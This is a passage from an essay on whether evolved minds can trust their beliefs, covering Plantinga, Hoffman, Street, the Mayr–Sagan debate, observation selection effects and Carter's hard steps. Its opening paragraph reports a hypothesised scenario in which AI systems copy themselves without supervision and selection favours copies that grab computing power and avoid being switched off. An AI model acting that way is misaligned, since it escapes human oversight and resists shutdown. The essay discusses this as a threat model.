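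Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems "went feral" by copying themselves without human supervision. If the copies varied and competed for computing power, selection would favour those that were best at acquiring it and at avoiding being switched off. People would then have created a new form of natural selection that they did not control. The systems might eventually take charge of their own design, which would end that blind process, but the minds governing evolution would no longer be human.

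## Whether evolved minds can judge their own origins

On 3 July 1881, Darwin wrote to thank William Graham, a philosopher and lecturer in mathematics, for his book *The Creed of Science*. Darwin shared Graham's conviction that the universe was not the result of chance, but he always then had a "horrid doubt" about whether the human mind's convictions were worth anything if it had developed from the minds of lower animals. "Would any one trust in the convictions of a monkey's mind", he asked. The doubt matters here because everyone who explains or judges human intelligence has to rely on that same intelligence.

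Darwin's doubt about whether evolved minds can be trusted probably applied only to some beliefs. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's “horrid” doubt, in context*, traces it through Darwin's letters and autobiography and finds it only where he discusses God, purpose and similar questions that people tend to answer by intuition. In 1860, for example, Darwin told the botanist Asa Gray that such matters were too deep for the human intellect: "A dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton." On Wollen's reading, Darwin did not extend the doubt to conclusions that people reason out from evidence, such as evolution itself.

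Graham replied that even the narrower doubt did not persuade him. He argued that reasoning also developed from the minds of animals and nobody distrusts it for that reason, so we should not distrust convictions for that reason either.

### Plantinga's argument

The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga widened Darwin's doubt to cover everything a person believes. His target is naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He has no quarrel with evolution itself, which he thinks God may have guided. Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, argues roughly as follows:

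1. Natural selection acts on what animals do. It affects what they believe only through the effects of belief on behaviour.
2. A creature can behave in ways that help it survive and breed while most of its beliefs are false.
3. So if naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that human minds are reliable is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
4. Anyone who accepts naturalism and evolution, and sees this, has a reason not to trust their own mind.
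5. That reason applies to every belief their mind produces, including their belief in naturalism and evolution.
6. It is therefore irrational to accept the two together.

Plantinga supports the second step with an imaginary early human called Paul, who runs away when he meets a tiger. Paul might run because he wants to live and thinks the tiger will eat him. But he might instead want to pet the tiger and believe that running away is the best way to do it, or he might mistake the tiger for the signal to start a race. He runs in each case, so he survives whichever of these he believes.

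For the third step, Plantinga supposes that a belief is a structure of neurons. The electrical properties of those neurons move the muscles, and he finds it hard to see how what the belief is about could make any difference. He puts the chance that it makes no difference at 0.7, and the chance that minds would then be reliable at 0.2. If the content of beliefs does guide behaviour, he allows a 0.9 chance of reliability. The overall probability is the weighted average:

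0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

Plantinga admits that nobody can assign exact numbers here, and he thinks a vague estimate below one half is enough for his argument. But the estimate depends heavily on how likely it is that the content of beliefs guides behaviour. If that probability were 0.7 instead of 0.3, the estimate would be 0.69.

### Do true beliefs guide action better?

Paul's odd beliefs work because Plantinga chose them to fit a single encounter. A man who thinks that running away is the way to pet an animal will also run from a puppy he wants to pet. A false belief that leads to the right action when combined with one desire will often lead to the wrong action when combined with another, so true beliefs usually guide action better.

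Plantinga replies that a creature could make an error that affects all of its beliefs at once. If Paul thinks every plant and animal is a witch, he will believe that the tiger by the river is a dangerous witch. That belief is strictly false, but he will avoid the tiger as well as anyone. Even so, his beliefs contain a lot of accurate information about where tigers are and what they do. He is wrong mainly about witches, and that mistake does not affect his survival.

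Plantinga also assumes that useful false beliefs were as likely to evolve as true ones. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, object that selection acts only on variants that occur. Machine guns would have helped zebras against lions, but the variation needed to evolve them never arose. Plantinga would need to show that some of our ancestors had well-coordinated systems of false beliefs for selection to favour, and Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think any did.

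They also correct an inference that Plantinga draws from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that in the evolution of nervous systems truth "definitely takes the hindmost". Selection cannot favour true beliefs over false ones that produce exactly the same behaviour, but true beliefs may still be more likely to produce useful behaviour. Similarly, a low barometer reading is a good reason to expect rain, even though it adds nothing to the forecast once we know that a storm is approaching.

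These replies do not help if the content of a belief has no effect on behaviour. Law (2012) argues in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* that selection would favour true beliefs even then, provided that a belief's content is conceptually linked to the behaviour that goes with it. Suppose a brain state regularly sends thirsty animals to the river. It would be odd to interpret that state as the belief that the river is dry. If Law is right about the link, selection that favours animals that find water will also favour true beliefs about where water is.

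Plantinga also reaches a low probability by treating each belief as a coin toss. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs and each has an even chance of being true, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. But beliefs produced by the same eyes and memory are not independent. They may be nearly all true or nearly all false, so the calculation does not apply.

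### What would follow from a low probability

Fitelson and Sober argue that even if the probability were low, Plantinga's conclusion would not follow, because people may have reasons to trust their minds that do not come from evolutionary theory. An unknown probability is an even weaker ground for doubt, as Lee (2009) also argues in *Does Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism work?* Few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, but this is no reason to give it up. An argument against the claim that at least 90 per cent of our beliefs are true might also not count against the claim that at least half of them are. In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) conceded an error in a separate, preliminary argument but maintained that his main one was unaffected.

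Plantinga's best support for the fourth step is a pair of analogies. In the first, you buy a thermometer and then learn that the factory's owner deliberately makes some faulty instruments. You don't know how likely yours is to be faulty, but you would stop relying on it. In the second, an explorer on a distant planet finds a device that produces English sentences about things she cannot check, such as whether Caesar had eggs on toast before he crossed the Rubicon, and she has no reason to believe them.

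Both analogies are persuasive because the people in them have no other evidence. With a second thermometer or some melting ice, the buyer could check whether the first was accurate. Plantinga thinks that nobody can test their own mind this way, because every test relies on that mind. He quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who thought it ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him.

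Reid's point holds for a doubt that covers every faculty at once. But people can use some faculties to test others, as when they measure a line that looks longer than it is. Fitelson and Sober therefore recommend asking how reliable people are on each subject separately. They would not be surprised if evolution had made people good at practical matters that affect survival and less good at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Darwin seems to have meant something similar.

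### Hoffman's "fitness beats truth" theorem

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, doubts even the beliefs that seem safest, those about what is in front of our eyes. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) compares two kinds of creature that use different strategies to choose between things by how they look. Both have the same senses and know how common each state of the world is, how often it produces each sensation and how much fitness it brings.

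- A "Truth" creature takes the single most probable cause of each sensation, then chooses the sensation whose supposed cause brings the most fitness.
- A "Fitness-only" creature averages fitness over all the possible causes of each sensation, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two sensations, which we can call red and green.

| Food | Share of all food | Fitness gained | Chance of looking red | Chance of looking green |
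|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| B | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Red food is most likely to be B, which gives 4 units of fitness, and green food is most likely to be C, which gives 3, so the Truth creature chooses red. But one green item in five is the excellent food A, compared with one red item in 13. On average, red food gives 5 units of fitness and green food gives 6.6, so the Fitness-only creature chooses green and will eventually replace the Truth creature.

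The theorem generalises the example. If there are n possible sensations, and every fitness function and every distribution of world states counts equally, the probability that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This minimum is one third for four sensations and about 98 per cent for 100. Hoffman concludes that perception hides reality behind a useful display. *Objects of consciousness* compares seeing a lion to seeing a blue rectangular icon on a computer screen. Seeing the icon does not mean that the file inside the computer is blue and rectangular.

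The mathematics does not support such a strong conclusion. The Fitness-only creature wins by using accurate probabilities for every possible cause, while the Truth creature discards all but one. The winner therefore uses more of the truth about the world. Prakash and colleagues say that they gave both creatures this knowledge only to compare them on equal terms, and that real perception does not work by inference about an objective world. If real perception does not work that way, the theorem does not describe it.

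Counting every fitness function equally also matters. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* defends this assumption in a related proof, on the grounds that any other weighting would need a justification. Ordinary physics and chemistry seem to provide one. Drinking slightly more water usually has nearly the same effect as drinking slightly less, whereas in most of the functions counted, fitness changes randomly from one amount to the next.

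### Creatures with many goals

Real animals use the same senses for many purposes. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) simulated the evolution of creatures with several tasks and one fixed perceptual system, and the fittest creatures perceived the world accurately. Senses that distinguish only good fruit from bad might be ideal for feeding, but an animal with only those senses could not tell a branch from a snake.

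Even a single need can require accurate perception. An animal, for example, does best with a moderate amount of salt. If it could sense only how far its salt level was from the ideal, too much and too little would feel the same, and it would not know whether to look for salt or avoid it. In *Between Interface and Truth*, Dalla Riva attributes this kind of argument to a 2015 paper by Anderson, and proves mathematically that when one perceptual system has to serve many tasks, selection favours keeping exactly those distinctions between states of the world that matter to some task. Hoffman's result is the special case of a single task.

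Animals can still miss part of the truth. They can lose distinctions that never affect them, and if their senses cannot register everything useful, the most important tasks take priority. Dalla Riva's example is a bird of prey that detects movement very finely but does less well with the textures of stationary objects. The proof assumes that the senses stay the same from task to task and only the response changes. Where that holds, the argument applies especially well to intelligent animals, because the ability to solve new problems is useful only to an animal whose problems keep changing.

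### False alarms and accurate beliefs

An animal can be right to act as if something improbable were true. Suppose that it hears a rustle in the grass, and that there is a 2 per cent chance of a predator. Staying costs 100 units of fitness if a predator is there, and fleeing costs 1 if none is. The other two outcomes cost nothing. The average costs are:

- always fleeing: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98
- never fleeing: 0.02 × 100 = 2

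If a rustle has a 2 per cent chance of being a predator, and fleeing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above about 1 per cent, selection favours fleeing every time, although 49 alarms out of 50 are false. This bias in behaviour does not require a false belief. An animal that correctly judged the chance to be 2 per cent would flee just as often as one convinced that every rustle is a predator, so an observer could not tell them apart.

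The two animals would behave differently if conditions changed. When food is scarce, leaving it might mean a loss of 3 units instead of 1. An animal that always fled would then lose 2.94 units on average, while one that stayed would still lose 2, so the accurate animal would stay and the other would keep fleeing. Accuracy also helps when the evidence varies. Suppose half of all rustles happen on windy days, when the chance of a predator is 0.5 per cent, and half on calm days, when it is 3.5 per cent. An animal that knows this will flee only on calm days, and its average loss will fall from 0.98 units to about 0.73.

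Natural selection could still favor a fixed false belief if judging the odds took too much time or brain tissue. Evolved error is most likely where one kind of mistake is much less harmful than the opposite kind and experience seldom reveals it. An inflated belief in one's own importance may well be such an error.

### Street's dilemma about values

Value judgements are harder to defend than perceptions, because it is unclear how getting them right would have helped anyone survive. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give an example in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it either way. According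 to a debunking argument about values, evolution likewise would have given us our value judgements whether or not they were true.

In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street posed a dilemma for realists about value, who think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone's attitude to them. Selection has strongly influenced what people value. If that influence had nothing to do with the truth about value, our values could be right only by an extraordinary coincidence. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value. That is a scientific claim, and a simpler explanation is that people who cared about their children raised more of them, whether or not there was any independent truth about what they ought to care about.

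The dilemma applies to the judgement that human intelligence is an achievement. Clever people can gain allies, partners and status, so a tendency to admire cleverness could have spread whether or not cleverness was admirable. Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* that if people lived like hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Bees capable of ranking species might likewise do so by loyalty to the hive rather than by intelligence.

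The judgement that intelligence is a disaster is no more reliable. It often rests on a horror of extinction, or on a feeling that people with few children have failed. Selection could have produced both attitudes for equally practical reasons, so Street's argument doesn't support either judgement about intelligence.

Street herself responds by giving up realism. She defends constructivism, the view that values depend on the attitudes of those who hold them, somewhat as etiquette does. A person could still be wrong to admire intelligence if doing so conflicted with her other values. But creatures with a different evolutionary history might be right to think intelligence worthless.

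A realist can reply that people need no special sense for value because selection gave them a general ability to reason, which they also use to study infinite numbers and other things that never affected their ancestors' survival. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines selfish values but not universal benevolence. Selection readily explains why people care about themselves and their relatives, but it is much less able to explain the conviction that a stranger's suffering matters just as much. Another realist, David Enoch, argues that if survival is at least somewhat good, selection will have pushed people's values towards something good without anyone having to perceive its goodness.

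Enoch's reply assumes that survival is good, which is one of the judgements in dispute. The appeal to reason is stronger, but people have to reason about value from values they already hold, and selection influenced those. Mathematicians also start from assumptions, but engineers can discover bad arithmetic when a bridge falls down. People who are wrong about whether intelligence is an achievement get no such clear sign of their mistake.

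### Global and local doubt

Doubting all our beliefs because our minds evolved also means doubting that they evolved. Biologists concluded that minds evolved after studying fossils, anatomy and DNA, and they relied on evolved eyes and reasoning to do so. If those faculties can't be trusted, neither can the evidence for evolution, and the reason for the doubt disappears. Plantinga accepts this and uses it to argue that nobody can rationally believe in both naturalism and evolution.

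Giving up naturalism doesn't solve the problem. Fitelson and Sober point out that theists who trust their minds because God designed them have to use those same minds to reach that conclusion. Plantinga can answer that theism doesn't create the doubt, but his case still depends on his estimate of how likely unguided evolution is to produce reliable minds.

Hoffman faces a similar charge, because he starts from a theory about organisms competing for resources and concludes that we do not perceive such things as they are. He replies in *There will never be a theory of everything* that scientific theories are provisional models that lead to their own replacement by deeper ones. This is a fair defence of using evolutionary theory to find its own limits, but a weaker defence of his claim about how selection shaped our senses, which we have reason to believe only if the theory is roughly right.

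A local doubt concerns only some beliefs, so people can use their other beliefs to test them. Darwin's letter to Graham contains a belief that deserved such a test. Shortly after asking about the monkey, he predicted that the "higher civilised races" would before long eliminate many "lower races" throughout the world. He did not apply his doubt to this prediction, although it placed his own society at the top and people can be drawn to a belief that flatters them whether or not it is true.

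Beliefs about human intelligence deserve suspicion because they can flatter the people who hold them. When people list evolution's greatest successes, they tend to put large brains first, although most successful lineages have never had large brains. Pessimism can be flattering too, because people who call intelligence a disaster may see themselves as unusually clear-sighted.

### Checks that can restore trust

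Graham asked why evolution should cast doubt on convictions but not on reasoning. A good answer is that people can catch mistakes in reasoning more easily than mistakes in their intuitions about purpose. An evolved belief becomes more trustworthy when it passes a check that would go wrong for different reasons than the belief would.

Measurement is one such check, because the weight a scale shows does not depend on what its user thinks of the brain. But people can still misinterpret accurate measurements. Wallace could have measured every skull correctly and still been wrong about how much intelligence hunter-gatherers needed.

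Predictions are useful because they can fail. The prediction about habitat and brain size in octopuses and their relatives did not fail, but the 2012 forecast of rising birth rates in rich countries has failed so far.

Rival researchers look for errors that a theory's supporters would rather not find, as the critics of the first guppy learning test did. Their criticism is less useful when they share the supporters' bias. For example, nineteenth-century Europeans who argued about why their societies were superior seldom questioned the assumption of superiority.

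Suppose two checks each pass a false claim one time in ten. If their errors are independent, both will pass it one time in 100. If the same bias causes all the errors in both, both will pass it one time in ten, so the second check adds nothing.

Probability theory provides a rule for weighing claims about our own origins:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

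If people would feel equally convinced whether a claim was true or false, the ratio is 1 and their conviction should not change the odds. The claim may still be true, like the belief about baobab trees, but it needs other support. We should therefore give weight to evidence that would probably have been different if the claim were false, and none to how natural or flattering the claim feels.

Hominin skulls are evidence that brains grew within species, because they could have shown no growth. The feeling that evolution was leading up to intelligence is not evidence that it was, since any species able to consider the idea would have to be intelligent (an observation selection effect) and would probably like the idea. Measurement and prediction can establish what intelligence has done and may do, but not whether it is an achievement or a disaster. That judgement has to survive criticism from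 people who value other things.

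## What a single case can show about rarity and survival

Human beings are the only species known to have built a radio telescope. In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated what that one case implies about intelligence on other planets. Their disagreement raises the harder questions of how likely intelligence was to evolve at all and how long it tends to last.

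### The debate between Mayr and Sagan

Sagan supported the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, in which astronomers listen for radio signals from other civilisations. Mayr thought the search was bound to fail. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*, he estimated that perhaps 50 billion species had lived on Earth and that only one had achieved the intelligence needed for a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved scores of times. Mayr could think of only two explanations: either natural selection does not favour high intelligence at all, since millions of species survive without it, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire, partly because brains use so much energy.

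PBS's *Is Intelligent Life Inevitable?* quotes a November 2000 interview in which Mayr put the first explanation more bluntly. He said that beetles had got along fine and that "It doesn't pay to be smart." The success of beetles shows that a lineage can thrive without much intelligence, but it doesn't show that intelligence is useless to animals that have it, any more than the success of earthworms shows that eyes are useless. Spatial memory, for example, benefits mountain chickadees. Mayr's second explanation is easier to defend.

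Sagan replied that, other things being equal, it is better to be smart than stupid. Mayr answered that bacteria, fungi and plants should then have become smart too. But other things are seldom equal, because brains use a lot of energy. Sagan also pointed out that astronomers were looking for any creature able to build a radio telescope, not specifically for humans. Such a creature might evolve by many routes. Even if each route is very unlikely, the chance that at least one succeeds could be substantial.

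Sagan's best objection to Mayr was that the figure of one in 50 billion is evidence about other planets only if we can generalise from Earth. But if we can, then a planet with billions of species produces a technological one well before its star dies.

A short calculation supports him. Mayr's figure is a rate per species, but the dispute was about planets. If a planet has 50 billion species over its history, and each has an independent one-in-50-billion chance of founding a civilisation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Mayr's count is therefore compatible with civilisations on most planets with life. It is also compatible with a chance per species a trillion times smaller, if Earth was extremely lucky.

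By the end of the exchange, Mayr said that he was discussing only the chance of detecting extraterrestrial intelligence with the available means, not whether such intelligence was possible. Sagan said that the only way to find out was to look.

### The phrase "lethal mutation"

People often credit Mayr with the idea that high intelligence is a "lethal mutation". Heinberg (2025), in *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?*, writes that Mayr reached this conclusion late in life and quotes passages from his debate with Sagan. The phrase is not in the debate. It appears to be a paraphrase by Noam Chomsky, who used it when summarising Mayr's argument.

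Mayr did not argue in the debate that intelligence kills the species that has it. He wrote that civilisations are inevitably short-lived, but he meant that they would have little time to exchange signals. A species can survive the fall of a civilisation, as people did in Mesopotamia after Sumer fell. Mayr put the average lifespan of a species at about 100,000 years, but he used that figure only to estimate how many species had existed.

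In genetics, a lethal mutation kills its carriers, usually before they can breed. Intelligence can't be lethal in that sense, or it would never have spread. The claim worth testing is that intelligence helps individuals for a long time and then destroys the species.

### When an individual advantage destroys a population

Selection can destroy a population, at least in theory. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes "evolutionary suicide", in which changes that raise the fitness of individuals drive their species extinct. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how this could happen if two defectors who meet have 0.9 offspring each instead of 1. Defection still spreads, but once nearly everyone defects, the population shrinks by about 10 per cent a generation. A million animals would then die out in about 130 generations, even if the climate and food supply stayed the same.

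A more realistic example concerns soil microbes that release enzymes to break down dead plants. The enzymes work outside the cell, so neighbours also absorb the food they release. In *A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation*, the growth rate of a mutant microbe is, in simplified form:

growth rate = (1 − share spent on enzymes) × food available − death rate

In a large population, one mutant's enzymes make almost no difference to the food available. A mutant that puts a smaller share of its resources into enzymes therefore always grows faster than its neighbours. Selection keeps reducing this share until the microbes release too little food to live on, and the population dies out.

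This outcome is far from inevitable. In a small population, chance sometimes eliminates the cheats or lets the cooperators take over. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, evolution usually makes the population more stable and destroys it only under special conditions. One of these is a strong Allee effect, in which a population below a certain size keeps shrinking, for example because animals cannot find mates. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* notes that evolutionary suicide occurs in many kinds of ecological model but that field and laboratory researchers have paid it little attention.

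Some uses of human intelligence have the same structure. A country that burns cheap coal keeps most of the benefit, while the whole world shares the warming. Heinberg argues that intelligence is dangerous for this kind of reason, and he also cites nuclear weapons, toxic chemicals and the destruction of other species. But these harms come from companies and states competing over decades, not from genes spreading over many generations, so evolutionary suicide is only an analogy. Unlike microbes, people can also recognise a shared danger and agree to limit it, though Heinberg doubts that they will do so in time.

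Intelligence can remove dangers as well as create them. Sagan put the chance of an asteroid or comet impact that would destroy civilisation at about one in 2,000 per century, and humans are the only animals that could detect such an object in advance or deflect it. Whether intelligence lengthens or shortens a species' life depends on whether it removes more risk than it creates, which nobody has measured.

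### What human history can and cannot add

Our species has existed for at least 200,000 years and has grown to eight billion people, so intelligence did not quickly destroy us. Most of that history is of little use for judging present dangers, however, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years. The extinction of other large-brained hominins is also hard to interpret. Researchers disagree about whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals extinct. If so, the Neanderthals died out because of another species' abilities, not their own.

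A species' record of survival is also biased, because only survivors can examine it. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets have just invented nuclear weapons, and each species has a 1 per cent risk of extinction a year, about 448 species will still be alive after 80 years. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, about 923 will be. In both cases, every surviving species will look back on 80 years without extinction. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Records of smaller disasters and near misses are more useful, because people usually survive to count them.

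We can't estimate from history how often technological species go extinct, because we know of only one and it is still alive. History can show particular ways a civilisation might fail, and whether people have learned to prevent them.

### Observation selection effects

The same bias, called an observation selection effect, affects any estimate of how easily intelligence evolves. It arises because only some conditions allow anyone to observe. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, compare a universe in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence arose on its own planet. This casts doubt on how much the evolution of intelligence on Earth reveals about other planets, but unlike the debunking arguments, it doesn't cast doubt on the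 observation that intelligence evolved here.

Suppose the universe has a trillion suitable planets, and consider two hypotheses about how often intelligence arises on them.

| | Half of planets | One planet in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of civilisations | 500 billion | 100 |
| Civilisations that find intelligence on their own planet | All | All |
| Weight from our existence, self-sampling assumption | 1 | 1 |
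| Weight from our existence, self-indication assumption | 5 billion | 1 |

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among, such as all intelligent beings. Every member of that class lives on a planet where intelligence arose, whichever hypothesis is true. Our existence therefore favours neither hypothesis, provided the universe is large enough to contain observers either way.

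The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist, in proportion to the number of observers. If civilisations are of similar size, there are five billion times as many observers under the first hypothesis as under the second (500 billion divided by 100). Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now favour the first by five billion to one.

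Shulman and Bostrom use a coin toss to show that the assumptions also give different answers in simpler cases. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone is in those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails, so under the self-sampling assumption heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, tails starts out 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people, and learning your room number then brings the odds back to even.

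Both assumptions have awkward consequences. Under self-sampling, the answer can depend on the reference class, and there is no agreed rule for choosing one. If the class includes only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, the odds stay even. Self-indication can make observation almost irrelevant, because anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. This is a good reason not to treat the five-billion-to-one result as a discovery about biology.

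The self-indication assumption makes our origin look ordinary, but it can also make our prospects look worse. Robin Hanson called whatever prevents lifeless planets from producing civilisations that spread through the galaxy the "Great Filter". If intelligence arises easily, something later must stop most civilisations from spreading, and self-destruction is one possibility. Another is that travel between stars is too hard. Many astronomers also see no puzzle in our failure to detect other civilisations, because they have searched so little of the sky.

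### Carter's hard steps

When intelligence appeared may be more informative than the fact that it appeared. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in 1983 that humans had evolved on a timescale similar to the Sun's lifetime, and he could see no reason why the two should be similar. According to more recent figures in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, intelligence took about 4 billion years to appear, and the brightening Sun will make complex life impossible in about another billion.

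Carter considered three possibilities and chose the third. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match would be an unexplained coincidence. If it usually took far longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would have to do so before their stars died, probably late in the time available.

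He suggested that the delay came from a few "hard steps", each essential to intelligence and likely to take longer than the time available. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), his original candidates were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". The chance of completing n such steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ.

Suppose Earth can support complex life for 5.5 billion years and people appeared after 4.4 billion, or 80 per cent of that time. If intelligent life requires n hard steps, each very unlikely, then 0.8ⁿ of the planets that produce it do so at least this early. That share is 80 per cent for one hard step, 21 per cent for seven and about 1 per cent for 20. Human evolution could therefore have needed a few hard steps, but probably not hundreds.

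If intelligence requires n hard steps, the average time left after the last one is about the whole habitable period divided by n + 1. Carter first assumed that Earth would remain habitable for about another five billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced that figure to about one billion, which suggests around four, since four steps in a habitable period of 5.5 billion years would leave an average of 1.1 billion. Carter returned to the problem in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

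Hanson used an example with locks to explain why the dates cannot show which steps were hardest. Suppose people have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In one successful run, they took about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The three hard locks took almost the same time because anyone who spent ten hours on one of them would have missed the deadline and been left out. Even a lock that normally took a million years would show a similar time.

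### How rare do the dates make intelligence?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a statistical model. They used the dates of four transitions: the origins of life, of complex cells with a nucleus, of sexual reproduction and of human intelligence. They assumed that each transition had a constant chance of happening per year once the previous one had occurred. The average wait for each was unknown, so they gave equal starting weight to every power of ten between a few minutes and ten billion billion years. They then updated those weights using the dates, correcting for the fact that nobody could observe a planet on which a transition came too late.

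| Chance of completing all four transitions while Earth is habitable | Weight before using the dates | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| More than one in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
| More than one in a trillion | 39% | 1.4% |
| More than one in a trillion trillion | 71% | 11% |

The dates of evolutionary transitions on Earth are strong evidence against short average waits, because a transition that usually takes a million years is very unlikely to have taken two billion. They are almost no evidence against long average waits, because on a planet where intelligence evolves, a step with an average wait of 100 billion years would take about as long as one with an average wait of a billion billion. Most of the remaining probability is therefore on average waits longer than Earth's habitable life.

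The model's estimate of how rare intelligence is depends heavily on the longest wait it allows, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. To put half the final weight on planets with a better than one in ten chance of success, they would have to limit the average wait for each transition to about four billion years. They consider that limit unrealistic because nobody knows enough about these transitions to rule out much longer waits. That is reasonable, but the most extreme figures then reflect our ignorance at least as much as evolution itself. The self-indication assumption would reverse the result by giving more weight to waits that produce more observers.

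### Did intelligence have to wait for oxygen?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) challenge Carter's assumption that nothing on Earth held evolution back. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live in a place permanently. The air has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less. On this account, humans appeared late because the planet became suitable late, and no evolutionary step needs to have been improbable.

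Mills and colleagues also question whether a step that seems to have happened once must have been difficult. There are other explanations:

- Earlier or later examples may have died out and left no trace. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. An amoeba, *Paulinella*, did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, so they could easily have vanished unnoticed.
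- The first lineage to succeed may occupy the available niche and keep competitors out.
- A successful lineage may destroy the conditions that allowed it to arise. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, removed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

Humans may have helped drive other intelligent hominins extinct and so kept out competitors. Sagan similarly pointed out that Europeans destroyed the Aztec state before anyone could find out whether it would have developed radio. The absence of a second intelligent species today is therefore poor evidence that one was unlikely to evolve.

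Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved hard steps. Their alternative works only if the rise in oxygen was fairly likely, and it may not have been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions could happen only after oxygen rose. Faster transitions became more plausible, but more than 60 per cent of the weight remained on a chance of less than one in a trillion. This result counts less against the alternative than it seems to, because much of that weight comes from the very long waits they allowed at the start. The geological explanation and the hard-steps model both fit the dates from Earth, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

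Distant planets could supply evidence that avoids the bias affecting Earth's own history, because our existence does not depend on what is in their air. If Mills and colleagues are right, astronomers should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many old, Earth-like planets. Such atmospheres should be rare if the origin of life or of photosynthesis was a hard step.

### Evidence that escapes the bias

Some of the evidence on Earth avoids it too. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, the use of echoes to find objects. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on only 1 per cent of planets with observers like us or on all of them. Under the self-sampling assumption, finding it on Earth favours the second possibility by 100 to 1. Observers could have existed without bats, so they were not guaranteed to find echolocation on their planet.

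Clever octopuses and crows are useful evidence for the same reason. Our existence required some line of animals to become intelligent, but it did not require learning, memory and tool use to evolve separately in other lines. The common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with a very simple nervous system, so these separate origins count against the idea that getting from such a worm to the abilities of a crow took extraordinary luck.

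This evidence is limited at both ends of that path. The worm already had neurons, and its nervous system may by luck have been unusually easy to extend. No other living species has human-level intelligence, so getting from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human might still be a hard step. Shulman lists both possibilities in a set of slides, alongside the simpler one that human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily. Timing limits the second possibility somewhat. Hard steps tend to be spread over the whole habitable period, so Shulman and Bostrom calculate that at most one is likely to have occurred in the roughly six million years since our line separated from the chimpanzees'.

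Shulman and Bostrom examined the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it in machines. The argument fails if evolution succeeded only through extraordinary luck, and under the self-sampling assumption, our existence cannot rule that out. The evidence from octopuses and crows restores part of the argument by making it less likely that evolution needed such luck to get from the first nervous systems to fairly clever animals.
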